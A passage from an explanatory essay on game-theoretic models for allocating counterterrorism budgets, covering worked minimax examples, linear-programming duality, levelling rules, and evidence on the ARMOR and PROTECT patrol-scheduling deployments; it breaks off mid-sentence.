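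Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that the attacker's choices often depend on things the experts don't know, which is another reason not to ask about them. The objection is fair, but it also applies to capabilities, since a group may have skills or suppliers that nobody has discovered. Missing these can do a lot of harm, because any attack the experts consider impossible is left out of the model. One precaution is to relax the doubtful limits on capabilities and see whether the best package changes. If it does, the defender knows where better intelligence would be most useful.

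Parnell and colleagues said that using their model required only a willingness to change perspective, not a major research programme. That seems optimistic for a large problem, because someone still has to estimate the damage from every attack under every package. There may be little evidence about attacks that have never happened.

### Errors in the structure

Some models are more detailed than their data justify. The 2006 assessment estimated the size of a smallpox epidemic using a model that started with one infected person and accounted for every possible path of transmission. The Council called the resulting precision illusory because the figures for how smallpox spreads were very uncertain. An analyst can check for this problem by running a much simpler model alongside the detailed one and varying the uncertain inputs in both. If changing the inputs affects the results far more than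 changing the model does, the extra detail is not helping.

Scaling the results can hide their absolute size, as it did when the department made its agents' risks add up to one. The Council guessed that the department meant well and wanted to make the estimates less stark. An analyst can test for this problem by halving all the damage figures and checking whether the reported results change.

Omitted attacks are harder to notice, and any error they cause makes a package look better than it is, because adding an attack to the list can raise the package's worst case but never lower it. Suppose the analyst had never thought of agent Y. Medicine for X would seem to reduce the worst case from 500 deaths to 300. In fact the terrorists would use Y, the expected number of deaths would be 600 and the purchase would have achieved nothing. Leaving out a response makes a package look worse than it is.

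The 2006 assessment considered only attacks that used a single agent. This could overstate how well a stockpile of one medicine, or a plan that relied on the same medical staff to treat every outbreak, would work against an attack that used several.

The analyst can look for omissions by going through the ways attackers respond to a new defence. Those described in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) include switching to another target or tactic, hiding from the defence, getting around it at the same target, attacking it directly and putting up with its effects. A list of only targets and weapons could easily miss an attack on the detectors or on the warehouse that holds the medicine.

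The Council recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It contrasted this with TOPOFF 3, the largest terrorism response exercise to that date, in which the organisers had scripted the attacks. Following a script lets players practise the response, but it can't reveal an attack that the script's writers overlooked. A red team can find such attacks if its members understand the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. Its findings don't show how to divide a budget, so the analyst has to add each new attack to the list and estimate its damage under every package. A sensible test is to give the red team the model's recommended package and ask for an attack that does more damage than the stated worst case.

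## Solving the three-stage model

Once the analyst has estimated the damage from every attack under every package, they can look for the package whose worst attack does the least harm. The defender's last move complicates the search, because a limited response may have to cover several possible attacks. Brown and colleagues wrote the problem as one formula, converted it into a form that ordinary software can solve, and tried it on an invented example small enough to check by hand.

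### The example

There are three attacks, a01 to a03, and the three investments mentioned earlier, which cost 2, 3 and 5 units. Packages d01, d02 and d03 each contain one investment, in order of increasing cost. Package d04 combines the 2-unit and 3-unit investments, and d05 combines the 3-unit and 5-unit investments. After an attack, the defender can carry out two mitigation activities, m01 and m02. Each cell lists the figures for a01, a02 and a03 in that order.

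| Package | Cost | Damage before any response | Reduction from m01 | Reduction from m02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d00 (nothing) | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| d01 | 2 | 10, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| d02 | 3 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| d03 | 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| d04 | 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| d05 | 8 | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

Each reduction is what the defender gets by putting all the available effort into one activity. The defender can also divide the effort, and half the effort brings half the reduction.

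A budget of 3 will buy either d01 or d02. Under d01, attack a01 does 10 units of damage and either activity takes off 1, which leaves 9. Under d02, a01 does only 6, so the defender has to worry about a02 and a03. Putting everything into m02 cuts a02 from 8 to 6 but leaves a03 at 7. Putting everything into m01 leaves them at 7 and 6. With half the effort on each activity, the damage is the same for both attacks:

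a02: 8 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 6.5

a03: 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.5

If the defender moves any effort from an equal split towards m02, a03 does more than 6.5 damage, and if the defender moves any towards m01, a02 does. The equal split is therefore the best response plan, and d02 is the best purchase.

The attacker can also guarantee an average of 6.5. Choosing a02 and a03 with equal probability causes 7.5 on average before any response. Activity m01 takes 1 off either attack, and m02 takes 2 off a02 and nothing off a03, so each reduces the average by 1. The average is therefore 6.5 however the defender divides the effort between them.

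With a budget of 5, the defender buys d04, and the dangerous attacks are then a01 and a03. If the defender puts a share s of the effort into m01 and the rest into m02, a01 does 4 − s damage and a03 does 5 − s − 2(1 − s) = 3 + s. The two are equal at s = 0.5, where each does 3.5. Attack a02 does only 2.

The half-and-half split comes from the numbers chosen and isn't a general rule. For example, the central vaccine stock for cities A and B reduced the loss by 30 in whichever city received it. If the defender had to divide the stock without knowing which city was under attack, the best plan would send five-sixths of it to A, and the loss would be 75 in either city.

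The next table gives the worst case for every package. Brown and colleagues report the first two kinds of worst case for the best package at each budget. The other entries, including the whole last column, are additional calculations from their tables.

| Package | Cost | Worst case, no response | Worst case, best divided response | Worst case if the defender identifies the attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
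| d00 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| d01 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| d02 | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| d03 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| d04 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| d05 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A planner with a budget of 2 who ignored the last move would see no reason to buy d01. The most expensive package, d05, is worse than d04 because neither of its activities does anything about a01. The first two units of budget reduce the damage by 1, the third by 2.5, and the next two by 3 between them, so the example doesn't quite show diminishing returns, although Brown and colleagues say it does. Solving the model for several budgets is worthwhile because a slightly larger one may buy much more protection.

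### The formula

For any number of packages, attacks and activities, Brown and colleagues write the defender's problem as a minimum of a maximum of a minimum:

z = min(w) max(x) min(y) [ Σ damage(d,a) × w(d) × x(a) − Σ mitigate(d,a,m) × x(a) × y(d,m) ]

The sign Σ means adding up over every combination of the letters that follow it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The expected damage when both sides choose as well as they can |
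| d, a, m | A package, an attack option and a mitigation activity |
| k | A type of resource that mitigation uses, such as aircraft or medical staff |
| damage(d,a) | Expected damage from attack a under package d, before any response |
| mitigate(d,a,m) | The reduction in that damage from activity m at full strength |
| w(d) | 1 if the defender buys package d, and 0 otherwise |
| x(a) | The probability that the attacker chooses attack a |
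| y(d,m) | The fraction of package d's effort that goes to activity m |
| r(k,d) | The amount of resource k that package d provides |
| q(k,d,m) | The amount of resource k that activity m uses at full strength |

The order of play runs from left to right. The defender chooses w to make the damage small, the attacker sees w and chooses x to make it large, and the defender then chooses y to make it small again. Four rules limit these choices:

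- The values of w(d) add up to 1, so the defender buys exactly one package.
- The values of x(a) add up to 1, because they are probabilities.
- For each resource k, Σ q(k,d,m) × y(d,m) ≤ Σ r(k,d) × w(d), so the response can't use more than the package provides.
- For each activity, y(d,m) ≤ w(d), so the defender can't use an activity from a package that nobody bought.

In the example there is one resource, effort. Every package provides one unit of it, and each activity uses one unit at full strength.

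### Turning three steps into one

Ordinary optimisation software can find a minimum or a maximum, but not a minimum of a maximum of a minimum. Brown and colleagues address this with linear programming, which covers problems whose goal and limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that maximises if the first minimises, and vice versa. When both have solutions, their best values are equal.

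Suppose the defender has bought d02, and write x1, x2 and x3 for the probabilities of the three attacks. The defender divides one unit of effort, y1 + y2 ≤ 1, to make the expected saving as large as possible:

saving = (x2 + x3) × y1 + 2 × x2 × y2

The dual of this small problem puts a price α on a unit of effort and looks for the lowest price at which neither activity saves more than it costs. That means α must be at least x2 + x3, the saving from m01, and at least 2 × x2, the saving from m02. The lowest such price equals the largest saving the defender can achieve, so it can replace the defender's last move in the attacker's problem:

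maximise 6 × x1 + 8 × x2 + 7 × x3 − α

subject to α ≥ x2 + x3, α ≥ 2 × x2, and x1 + x2 + x3 = 1

The attacker wants a low α, as the dual also requires, so a single maximisation now covers both moves. Its solution is x2 = x3 = 0.5 and α = 1, which gives a damage of 7.5 − 1 = 6.5.

The general version has a price α(k) for each resource and a price β(m) for the limit on each activity. With package d fixed, the attacker's problem becomes:

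maximise Σ damage(d,a) × x(a) − Σ r(k,d) × α(k) − Σ β(m)

subject to Σ q(k,d,m) × α(k) + β(m) ≥ Σ mitigate(d,a,m) × x(a) for every activity m

As before, the probabilities add up to 1, and no price can be negative.

Taking the dual again turns this maximisation into a minimisation, which matches the defender's first move. For d02, the result is:

minimise R

subject to R ≥ 6, R ≥ 8 − y1 − 2 × y2, R ≥ 7 − y1, and y1 + y2 ≤ 1

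There is one condition for each attack, and R is a ceiling that none of them can exceed. Brown and colleagues then let the package vary again, which gives the single minimisation they were after:

minimise R

subject to R ≥ Σ damage(d,a) × w(d) − Σ mitigate(d,a,m) × y(d,m) for every attack a

The rules for w and y still apply. The defender chooses a package and a response plan together to minimize the damage from the worst attack. The attacker's probabilities no longer appear in the model, but an analyst can recover them by fixing the best package and solving the attacker's problem again. An analyst can also find the second-best package by excluding the best one and solving again, and repeat this to find the next ones.

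Because w(d) must be 0 or 1, this is an integer linear program, which is harder to solve than an ordinary linear program but routine for commercial software. The conversion depends on x and y being able to take fractional values.

### A contest between two teams

The single minimisation needs a condition for every attack, and there can be very many. In the test grid of 69 power lines, for instance, there are 864,501 ways to choose four lines to destroy. Brown and colleagues therefore also give a version of Benders decomposition, a standard technique, that adds attacks only as needed. They compare it to a war game in which a defending team and an attacking team play repeatedly.

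The defending team proposes a package, and the attacking team finds the most damaging attack against it. The defending team then looks for the best package and response plan against all the attacks found so far, and the attacking team finds the most damaging attack against the new package. With the example's tables and enough money for any package, this process takes three rounds.

| Round | Package proposed | Lower bound | Attacking team's reply | Upper bound |
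|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d00 | 0 | a03 | 10 |
| 2 | d05 | 2 | a01 | 5 |
| 3 | d04 | 3.5 | a01 or a03, with equal probability | 3.5 |

In the first round the defender buys nothing, and attack a03 causes damage of 10. The defender then picks package d05, because m02 would cut the damage from a03 to 2. No other package does better against a03, so the defender can't guarantee damage below 2. But the attacker's best reply to d05 is a01, which causes damage of 5. Picking d05 therefore limits the damage to 5, so the lowest damage the defender can guarantee is between 2 and 5.

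The defending team next needs a package that works against both a03 and a01. It finds d04, which limits each attack to 3.5 if the defender splits the response equally. The attacking team can't find a worse attack, so the two bounds meet and the search ends.

The bounds are useful even if the analyst runs out of time. An analyst who stopped after the second round would have a package with a worst case of 5 and would know that no package could have a worst case below 2. The first proposal can also be a plan that an official already favours. The contest then either proves that the plan is the best available or finds a better one. Testing a plan this way is much like giving it to a human red team, except that the computer can try only the attacks on the analyst's list.

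### Knowing which attack has happened

The defender moves last in the formula but sees only the attacker's probabilities, not which attack took place. Brown and colleagues prove that when both sides can divide their efforts freely, swapping the order of their moves does not change the expected damage. The defender therefore gains nothing by moving last unless they learn something about the attack by waiting. The proof extends John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Each order of play leads to a linear program, and the two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal.

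The last column of the earlier table shows how much that information is worth. Under d02, identifying the attack lowers the worst case from 6.5 to 6. Under d04, it lets the defender choose the right activity, which brings both a01 and a03 down to 3 instead of 3.5. It is worth nothing under the other packages, where the defender has no difficult choice of response. The best package at each budget stays the same.

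The 0.5 is also the amount by which the formula may overstate the attacker's power. Brown and colleagues let the attacker mix options because this makes the problem much easier to solve. If a terrorist group must commit to one pathogen and the defender can recognise it in time, the worst case under d02 is 6. If the defender can't recognise it, a group that puts everything into a02 still does 6.5 against the divided response, so the higher figure is right even though nobody chose at random. The analyst should therefore ask whether the defender could tell the attacks apart, as well as whether the attacker would mix them.

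When there are only a few attacks, as here, the analyst can find the size of the overstatement by checking each one. Brown and colleagues warn that there is no general way to know how large it is. It can grow with each swap the analyst uses to reduce a long series of moves to two.

### When the worst attack is unlikely

Minimax protects against the most damaging attack on the list, however improbable it is. A further calculation from the same tables, again not in Brown and colleagues' paper, shows what this can cost. Suppose the budget is 3, there is no mitigation, and experts put the chances of a01, a02 and a03 at 25%, 50% and 25%. An analyst using an event tree would calculate:

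d01: 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.75

d02: 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 = 7.25

The event tree favours d01, although the worst-case damage is 10 with d01 and 8 with d02. A minimax defender buys d02, and would still buy it if the chance of a01 were one in a thousand. If the attacker then used a02, the damage would be 8 instead of the 5 it would have been with d01.

Attack a03 causes damage of 7 under either package, so the choice between packages depends on the probabilities of a01 and a02. Package d01 has the lower expected damage whenever a02 is more than 4/3 times as likely as a01. An expert would have to estimate that ratio for an attacker who has seen the defender buy d01 and knows that a01 would now do twice as much damage as a02.

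Adding the defender's response changes the event-tree answer. With the same odds, the defender would put all the effort into m02 under d02, which reduces the damage by 2 half the time and brings the expected damage to 6.25. Under d01, the expected damage falls only to 6.5. Both methods now choose d02, so their apparent disagreement about the attacker came partly from leaving out the defender's response.

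### All-or-nothing choices

Many real attacks and responses are all-or-nothing. An attacker either destroys a power line or doesn't, and a hospital either opens a spare ward or keeps it shut. In 2008, Brown and colleagues wrote that models with even two stages of such choices were difficult to solve and that they had no technology for solving models with three.

Part of the difficulty is built into the problem, because a defender who proposes a package of safeguards can't easily prove that it works. The proof has to rule out every possible attack, whereas a good answer to many other hard problems can be verified quickly once it is found. Computer scientists rank such problems into levels called the polynomial hierarchy, in which each extra alternation between opponents can add a level. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction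 games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, proved that protecting an electricity grid or a shortest route is among the hardest problems of the second level. If the defender's last move is itself a hard problem, the whole problem can be among the hardest of the third level. Some problems are this hard even when every item costs the same to protect and the same to attack.

Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues note that these problems have no compact single-stage version like the one Brown and colleagues derived using duality. However, the results are about the hardest cases, and researchers have solved some large problems exactly.

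Column-and-constraint generation, which Zeng and Zhao introduced in 2013, is a widely used method. *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) explains how it works. The method resembles the contest between two teams, except that whenever the attacking team finds a new attack, the defending team adds a separate response plan for it instead of relying on one plan for all attacks. On Brown and colleagues' tables, with an attacker who has to pick one attack, the teams would propose the same three packages and the upper bounds would be 10, 5 and 3. The final bound, 3, is the value for a defender who can identify the attack.

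Helfrich and Grass applied the method to 62 hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They described the attacker's possible steps through the hospitals' computer systems as a network of 20,611 points and 144,158 links, built partly from sampled data. The defender could strengthen those systems, arrange for hospitals to take each other's patients, or pay for backup capacity. The computation took five days and still required approximating the attacker's problem, because the measure of recovery time involved all-or-nothing variables and duality no longer applied directly. The approximation probably had little effect on the result, since recovery had a weight of only 0.01 in the objective, compared with 1 for lost service.

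Duality also fails when the response consists of all-or-nothing choices, such as which items to pack or which sites to open. *An Exact Method for Fortification Games* (Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues, 2021) handles these cases by using each attack to calculate a lower bound on the damage under every possible defence. For example, if an attack on certain roads lengthens a journey by a known amount, protecting one of those roads can save no more than the delay on that road. With enough of these bounds, the computer can rule out most defences without examining them individually.

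Leitner and colleagues tested the method on real road networks, where the defender protects a few roads, the attacker delays traffic on others, and the defender takes the shortest remaining route. The method solved 159 of 162 problems within four hours each. The largest network, New Jersey's, had 330,386 junctions and 1,202,458 road links, but the defender could protect only three to seven links and the attacker could hit only three to five. Raising the limits from three links each to seven for the defender and five for the attacker increased the average time on that network from about 14 minutes to nearly three hours. An earlier method by Lozano and Smith solved 156 of the 162 problems but did slightly better on the hardest group.

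So the size of the network is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Leitner and colleagues also tried a packing problem in which the defender protects some items, the attacker removes others, and the defender fills a bag with the most valuable selection of what remains. With only 35 to 55 items, five of the 100 problems were still unsolved after an hour. The computer has to solve the defender's last move again and again, and packing a bag as well as possible is hard, whereas finding the shortest route is easy even on a huge map.

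More general software can handle all-or-nothing choices at every stage. *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) describes a solver that tests whether any first move can keep the loss below a given limit. The solver collects the opponent's countermoves until it finds a first move that works against every possible countermove or proves that none exists, then repeats the search with a higher or lower limit. Each countermove adds its own copy of the later decisions, so the problem grows as the search goes on.

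Even an exact solution depends on the accuracy of its inputs. According to *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025), three-stage grid models require the analyst to fix both sides' budgets, and their solutions apply only to the specified grid configuration. Most also simplify the physics of how electricity flows. Solving the model many times with different inputs is impractical when each run takes days. Helfrich and Grass tested different budgets on a version with four hospitals instead of 62. Raising the defender's budget by 10% cut the total delay to patients' procedures by as much as 27%, so a modest error in the budget could matter a good deal, at least in the small version.

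## Dividing a budget among many targets

In the models so far, the defender picked one package from a list. But a defender can often split money for fences, cameras or staff among targets in any proportion, which allows too many splits to list. If the damage at each target depends only on what the defender spends there, the minimax split follows a simple rule and can be calculated by hand.

The defender starts with the target where an attack would do the most damage and spends there until the expected damage falls to that of the second-worst target. The defender then spends on both, keeping them equal, until they match the third, and so on until the budget runs out. An attack on any target that received money would then do the same damage. Any target already below that level gets nothing, because the attacker can do more damage elsewhere. The damage figures can account for the defender's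 response after each attack, so the same rule works in a three-stage model as long as spending at one target doesn't affect the response at another.

### Three targets and a budget of one

Suppose a defender has one unit to spend across three targets, where attacks would cause damage of 100, 60 and 30 if nothing were spent. Spending x on a target reduces the damage there from v to v × e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. The first unit spent on a target removes 63% of the damage and the second removes 63% of what is left, so returns diminish.

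Reducing the damage from an attack on the first target from 100 to 60, the same as on the second, takes ln(100/60) = 0.51 of the budget. The remaining 0.49 is split equally between these two targets, because equal spending reduces the damage at both by the same proportion. The first target ends up with 0.76 and the second with 0.24, and an attack on either does 47 in damage. The third gets nothing, since an attack there does only 30. No other split has a lower worst case, because getting the first target below 47 would mean taking money from the second, where the damage would then rise above 47.

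Now suppose experts put the odds of an attack on the three targets at 20%, 30% and 50%. A planner who trusts these odds wants the lowest average loss, and so divides the budget until the last penny spent on each target reduces that loss by the same amount. Weighted by the odds, the undefended losses are 20, 18 and 15, which are close enough that all three targets get money. The table compares the two plans with two cruder ones.

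| Rule | Spending on the three targets | Worst damage | Average loss at the experts' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 0.76, 0.24, 0 | 47 | 38.5 |
| Lowest average loss | 0.46, 0.36, 0.18 | 63 | 37.7 |
| In proportion to value | 0.53, 0.32, 0.16 | 59 | 37.8 |
| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 72 | 38.0 |

If the experts are right, levelling leaves an average loss 0.8 higher than the best plan does. If the attacker goes for the most damage, levelling leaves a loss 16 lower than that plan does. The trade-off isn't always this good. With odds of 10%, 10% and 80%, levelling would leave an average loss of 33.4, while a planner who trusted the odds could reduce it to 24.8.

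Someone who put the odds at 50%, 50% and 0% would also find that the levelled split gives the lowest average loss. Here the calculation produces the odds, as the National Research Council wanted.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. The second target gets money only when the budget exceeds 0.51, and the third only when it exceeds 1.90. The first target's share falls from 100% when the budget is very small to 52% when the budget is 3. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* likewise finds that a defender with a smaller budget should spend a larger share of it on the most valuable target, in a model where the attacker also has a budget to divide. It also finds that a defender who plans for one attack when there could be several suffers higher expected losses.

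Governments have often divided money in ways closer to the bottom rows of the table. After September 2001, the US Congress set up a fund to help states prepare for terrorism and other emergencies. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) reports that the states shared more than a third of the money equally and received the rest according to population, regardless of the targets in each state.

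### Whether to spread or concentrate

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) concludes that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while a defender facing an adversary should spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites. This seems at first to contradict the example above, in which the planner with fixed odds spread the money more widely than the one facing an adversary.

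The difference comes from how damage falls with spending, which Golany and colleagues assumed to be linear. Suppose each unit of spending removes 50 units of damage at any of the three targets, until none is left. At the experts' odds, a unit spent on the third target prevents 25 units of damage on average, against 15 at the second and 10 at the first. Returns don't diminish, so the planner spends on the third target until it is completely safe, which takes 0.6 of the budget. The other 0.4 goes to the second target, and an attack on the first still does 100 units of damage. Levelling would put 0.9 into the first target and 0.1 into the second, for a worst case of 55.

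Neither "spread" nor "concentrate" is therefore a safe summary of how to defend against an adversary. The levelling rule itself holds for both kinds of curve. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give it as a formula for straight-line damage:

spending at site i = (bᵢ − θ) / aᵢ, or zero if bᵢ is below θ

Here bᵢ is the damage at site i if it is undefended, aᵢ is the damage that one unit of spending removes there, and θ is the common level. The defender finds θ by requiring the spending at all sites to add up to the budget.

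They also proved that a larger budget never requires the defender to take money away from a site, so the defender can buy protection in stages. But this holds fully only when there is one kind of resource. In their counterexample, attacks on two sites would do damage of 2 and 1. The defender has one unit of a resource, say guards, that reduces damage by 1 at the first site or 0.6 at the second. The defender puts the guards at the first site, so an attack on either site does damage of 1. Later the defender gets two units of a second resource, say cameras, each of which reduces damage by 0.8 at the first site or 0.2 at the second. If the guards stay where they are, the defender can reduce the worst-case damage only to 0.68. If the guards move to the second site and all the cameras go to the first, it falls to 0.4. A defender who expects to buy cameras later should therefore keep the guards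 movable.

All these calculations assume that the attacker values damage as the defender does. Powell showed in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that when the two sides value the sites differently, a defender who moves first should still keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The defender should then level the attacker's gains, which it may not know (the next section covers this problem).

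### Sharing the budget with natural disasters

Many defenders also have to prepare for events that nobody chooses. Powell (2007) analysed threats with both strategic and non-strategic sources, such as disease, which can come from a terrorist or from nature. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, built a similar model in which the attacker chooses how much effort to put into each target. They found, much as Powell had, that if a defender funds protection against both terrorism and natural disasters, the last unit spent on each should do equal good.

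The benefit of each unit spent against terrorism is hard to estimate because the attacker may respond by trying harder. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the chance of damage is a / [10 × (a + d + 1)], where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending. Each unit of effort costs the attacker 1, and success is worth 500. With no defence, the attacker's best effort is about 6.1, which gives an 8.6% chance of damage. If the defender spends 11.5 and the attacker's effort stays the same, the chance falls to 3.3%. But the attacker does best by roughly doubling the effort to 12.5, so the chance falls only to 5%. Beyond this point, more defence makes the attacker try less, and spending 49 deters the attack. If the attacker values success at only 25, any defence reduces the effort, and spending 1.5 deters the attack.

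Having several targets also makes protection against terrorism less effective. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender has only one target, which is worth protecting against terrorism but not against disasters. If there is a second target that the attacker values 30 times as much, the attacker ignores the first. The defender then protects the first target against disasters instead, and spends on terrorism protection at the second.

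In the levelling example, one unit of spending reduces a single target worth 100 to 37. Split equally among 20 such targets, the same unit reduces the worst case only to 95, because protecting just one would send the attacker to another. Flood defences at one site, by contrast, keep their value whatever happens at the other 19.

Zhuang and Bier concluded that the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. They exempted intelligence and border security from this criticism, since these protect every target at once. The conclusion depends on the attacker having limited effort to redirect. If attacker effort and defender spending are both unlimited, and each extra unit costs the same as the last, each target becomes a separate problem in their model. They intended the results as qualitative and did not expect anyone to use the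 model for specific decisions, because its parameters are hard to estimate.

### Guards who move

A defender who can't split a guard between two targets can divide the guard's nights between them, as with the patrol at sites A and B. Suppose the targets are worth 100 and 60, and the guard prevents all damage wherever he stands. If he always stands at the first, the attacker chooses the second and does 60 in damage. If he stands at the first with probability p, an attack there does 100 × (1 − p) in damage on average, and an attack on the second does 60 × p. These are equal when p is 0.625, which makes the expected loss 37.5.

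This is the levelling rule again, applied to the guard's time instead of money. The guard would never visit a third target worth 30. How often the guard visits each target matters as much as the randomness. A guard who chose between the first two targets by tossing a coin each night would leave an expected loss of 50 at the first. One who visited all three equally often would leave an expected loss of 66.7 there, which is worse than always guarding the first.

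In the 2012 model of Golany and colleagues, the defender gains nothing by hiding how the money is split, because they can guarantee the same loss whether or not the attacker sees it. In the patrol example, the guard does have to hide tonight's posting, although the long-run odds of each posting can be public.

Researchers call this a Stackelberg security game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who can commit to a probability of covering each target, instead of a fixed choice of which to cover, and an attacker who picks one target. Each side has one payoff if the attacked target is covered and another if it is not, and the game need not be zero-sum.

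When the players' payoffs aren't opposed, the leader can benefit from the public commitment itself. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small game. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same moment, the leader picks A, which gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B first, the follower prefers D, and the leader gets 3. Committing to a fair coin toss between A and B raises the leader's average to 3.5, because the follower still prefers D.

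### Airports, aircraft and ports

Pita and colleagues built ARMOR, a scheduling program, for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police began using it on a trial basis in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November 2007 to assign dog teams to its terminals. The police could not cover every road and terminal at once, and an attacker who watched a fixed schedule could learn to avoid the checkpoints and dog teams.

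In the checkpoint model, the police choose a combination of roads, and the attacker picks one road or decides not to attack. The program allows for several types of attacker with different abilities and aims, and needs a probability for each type. It searches jointly for how often the police should use each combination and which road each type of attacker will choose, requiring that road to be the type's best response to the police's frequencies. It then draws schedules at random. Officers can override a schedule, and the program warns them if their changes make it much less effective.

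Drivers can see a checkpoint, so an attacker with an accomplice watching the roads on the morning of an attack would know more than the long-run odds of meeting one. The police now move checkpoints during the day, which makes such scouting less useful.

Kim and colleagues list the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard as other users of these games. The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, schedules port patrols. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reported that Boston adopted it in April 2011 and New York in early 2012, before the Coast Guard extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach. PROTECT uses a model called quantal response, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. The paper *PROTECT* describes this as probably the first use of that model in a real deployment.

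### Evidence that the schedules worked

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), written by several of ARMOR's developers, reviews the evidence. In their model of the airport, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected it better than six teams that visited every terminal equally often. The result didn't depend much on how the attacker chose between equally good targets. Quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack also hardly changed the checkpoint schedules. But the comparison assumes that attackers choose as modeled and that the experts' payoffs are roughly right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that other errors in the payoffs could change the schedule a great deal.

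They tested the first of those assumptions in the laboratory. Volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, and earned more money if they did well. Some could see exactly how often the pirates guarded each place, while others had less information or none. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform random ones in every condition. This is stronger evidence than the calculation alone because real people were trying to defeat the schedules. However, volunteers playing for small rewards may not behave like terrorists.

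The airport's own records are harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including one vehicle with 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues found this encouraging but "not conclusive". They gave no figure for the months before ARMOR and no count of the vehicles searched, and a driver with a gun isn't necessarily planning an attack. Before ARMOR, the police also ran only one checkpoint each day, which stayed in place all day and followed a fixed sequence of roads. Afterwards, a larger budget let them run several. Officers would probably have found more guns with more checkpoints under any schedule.

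Airport police officials praised the system, and Israeli transport-security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. The police hadn't used their power to change its schedules, which Taylor and colleagues took as a sign of confidence. These opinions are some evidence in the system's favour, since experienced officers would probably notice an obvious flaw, but we can't infer from them how many attacks the schedules prevented.

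That number is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many attackers gave up. When attacks are rare, a long period without one is weak evidence that the new schedule works. If an airport averaged one attack every 20 years, it would have a 78% chance of going five years without an attack even if the schedule did nothing. Switching the system on and off on different days would give a fairer comparison, but Taylor and colleagues considered this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

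The evidence for the other deployments is thinner. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success, but the Coast Guard's approval is again not a measure of attacks prevented. Kim and colleagues, who propose similar games for overseeing AI systems, say that the deployments saved the US government over $100 million. One of Kim's coauthors, Milind Tambe, helped develop ARMOR and PROTECT. Even if the figure is right, the savings could come from covering the same targets with fewer staff, and would not show that attackers stayed away.

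The case for these schedules is strongest when they are compared with what the airport did before. A patient observer can predict which road will be clear if checkpoints follow a fixed sequence, and a random schedule prevents this at little cost. It is less certain that the game-theoretic weights add much beyond simple randomness, because the evidence comes mainly from the model and the laboratory games. Police could test this further by having people pose as attackers and try to get past both weighted and simple random schedules. Taylor and colleagues rated tests with real staff and equipment as the most realistic kind, but also very expensive, and such a test would still not measure how many attackers the schedules deterred.

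## Representing an attacker whose aims are uncertain

Minimax assumes the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. Gordon Woo, who models terrorism risk, pointed out that an al-Qaeda attack meant to inspire followers needs a target that people in the Middle East will recognise. The Statue of Liberty could therefore attract terrorists more than the likely deaths and economic damage would suggest. Terrorists may also lack access to a weapon the defender dreads, such as smallpox, or be unwilling to use it because the epidemic could reach their own communities.

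A defender rarely knows these things for certain, but may know enough to put probabilities on them.

### An attacker with different values

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyses a defender who knows only a probability distribution for how much the attacker values each target. An earlier report of the same name (Bier, 2005) explains the model's implications for policy.

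In the simplest version there are two targets and the attacker will strike one of them. An attack on target 1 succeeds with probability p₁. Success costs the defender d₁ and is worth a₁ to the attacker. The same symbols with a 2 describe target 2. Spending on a target lowers its chance of a successful attack, with diminishing returns, but never to zero. The attacker sees both chances and picks the target with the larger a × p. From the defender's point of view:

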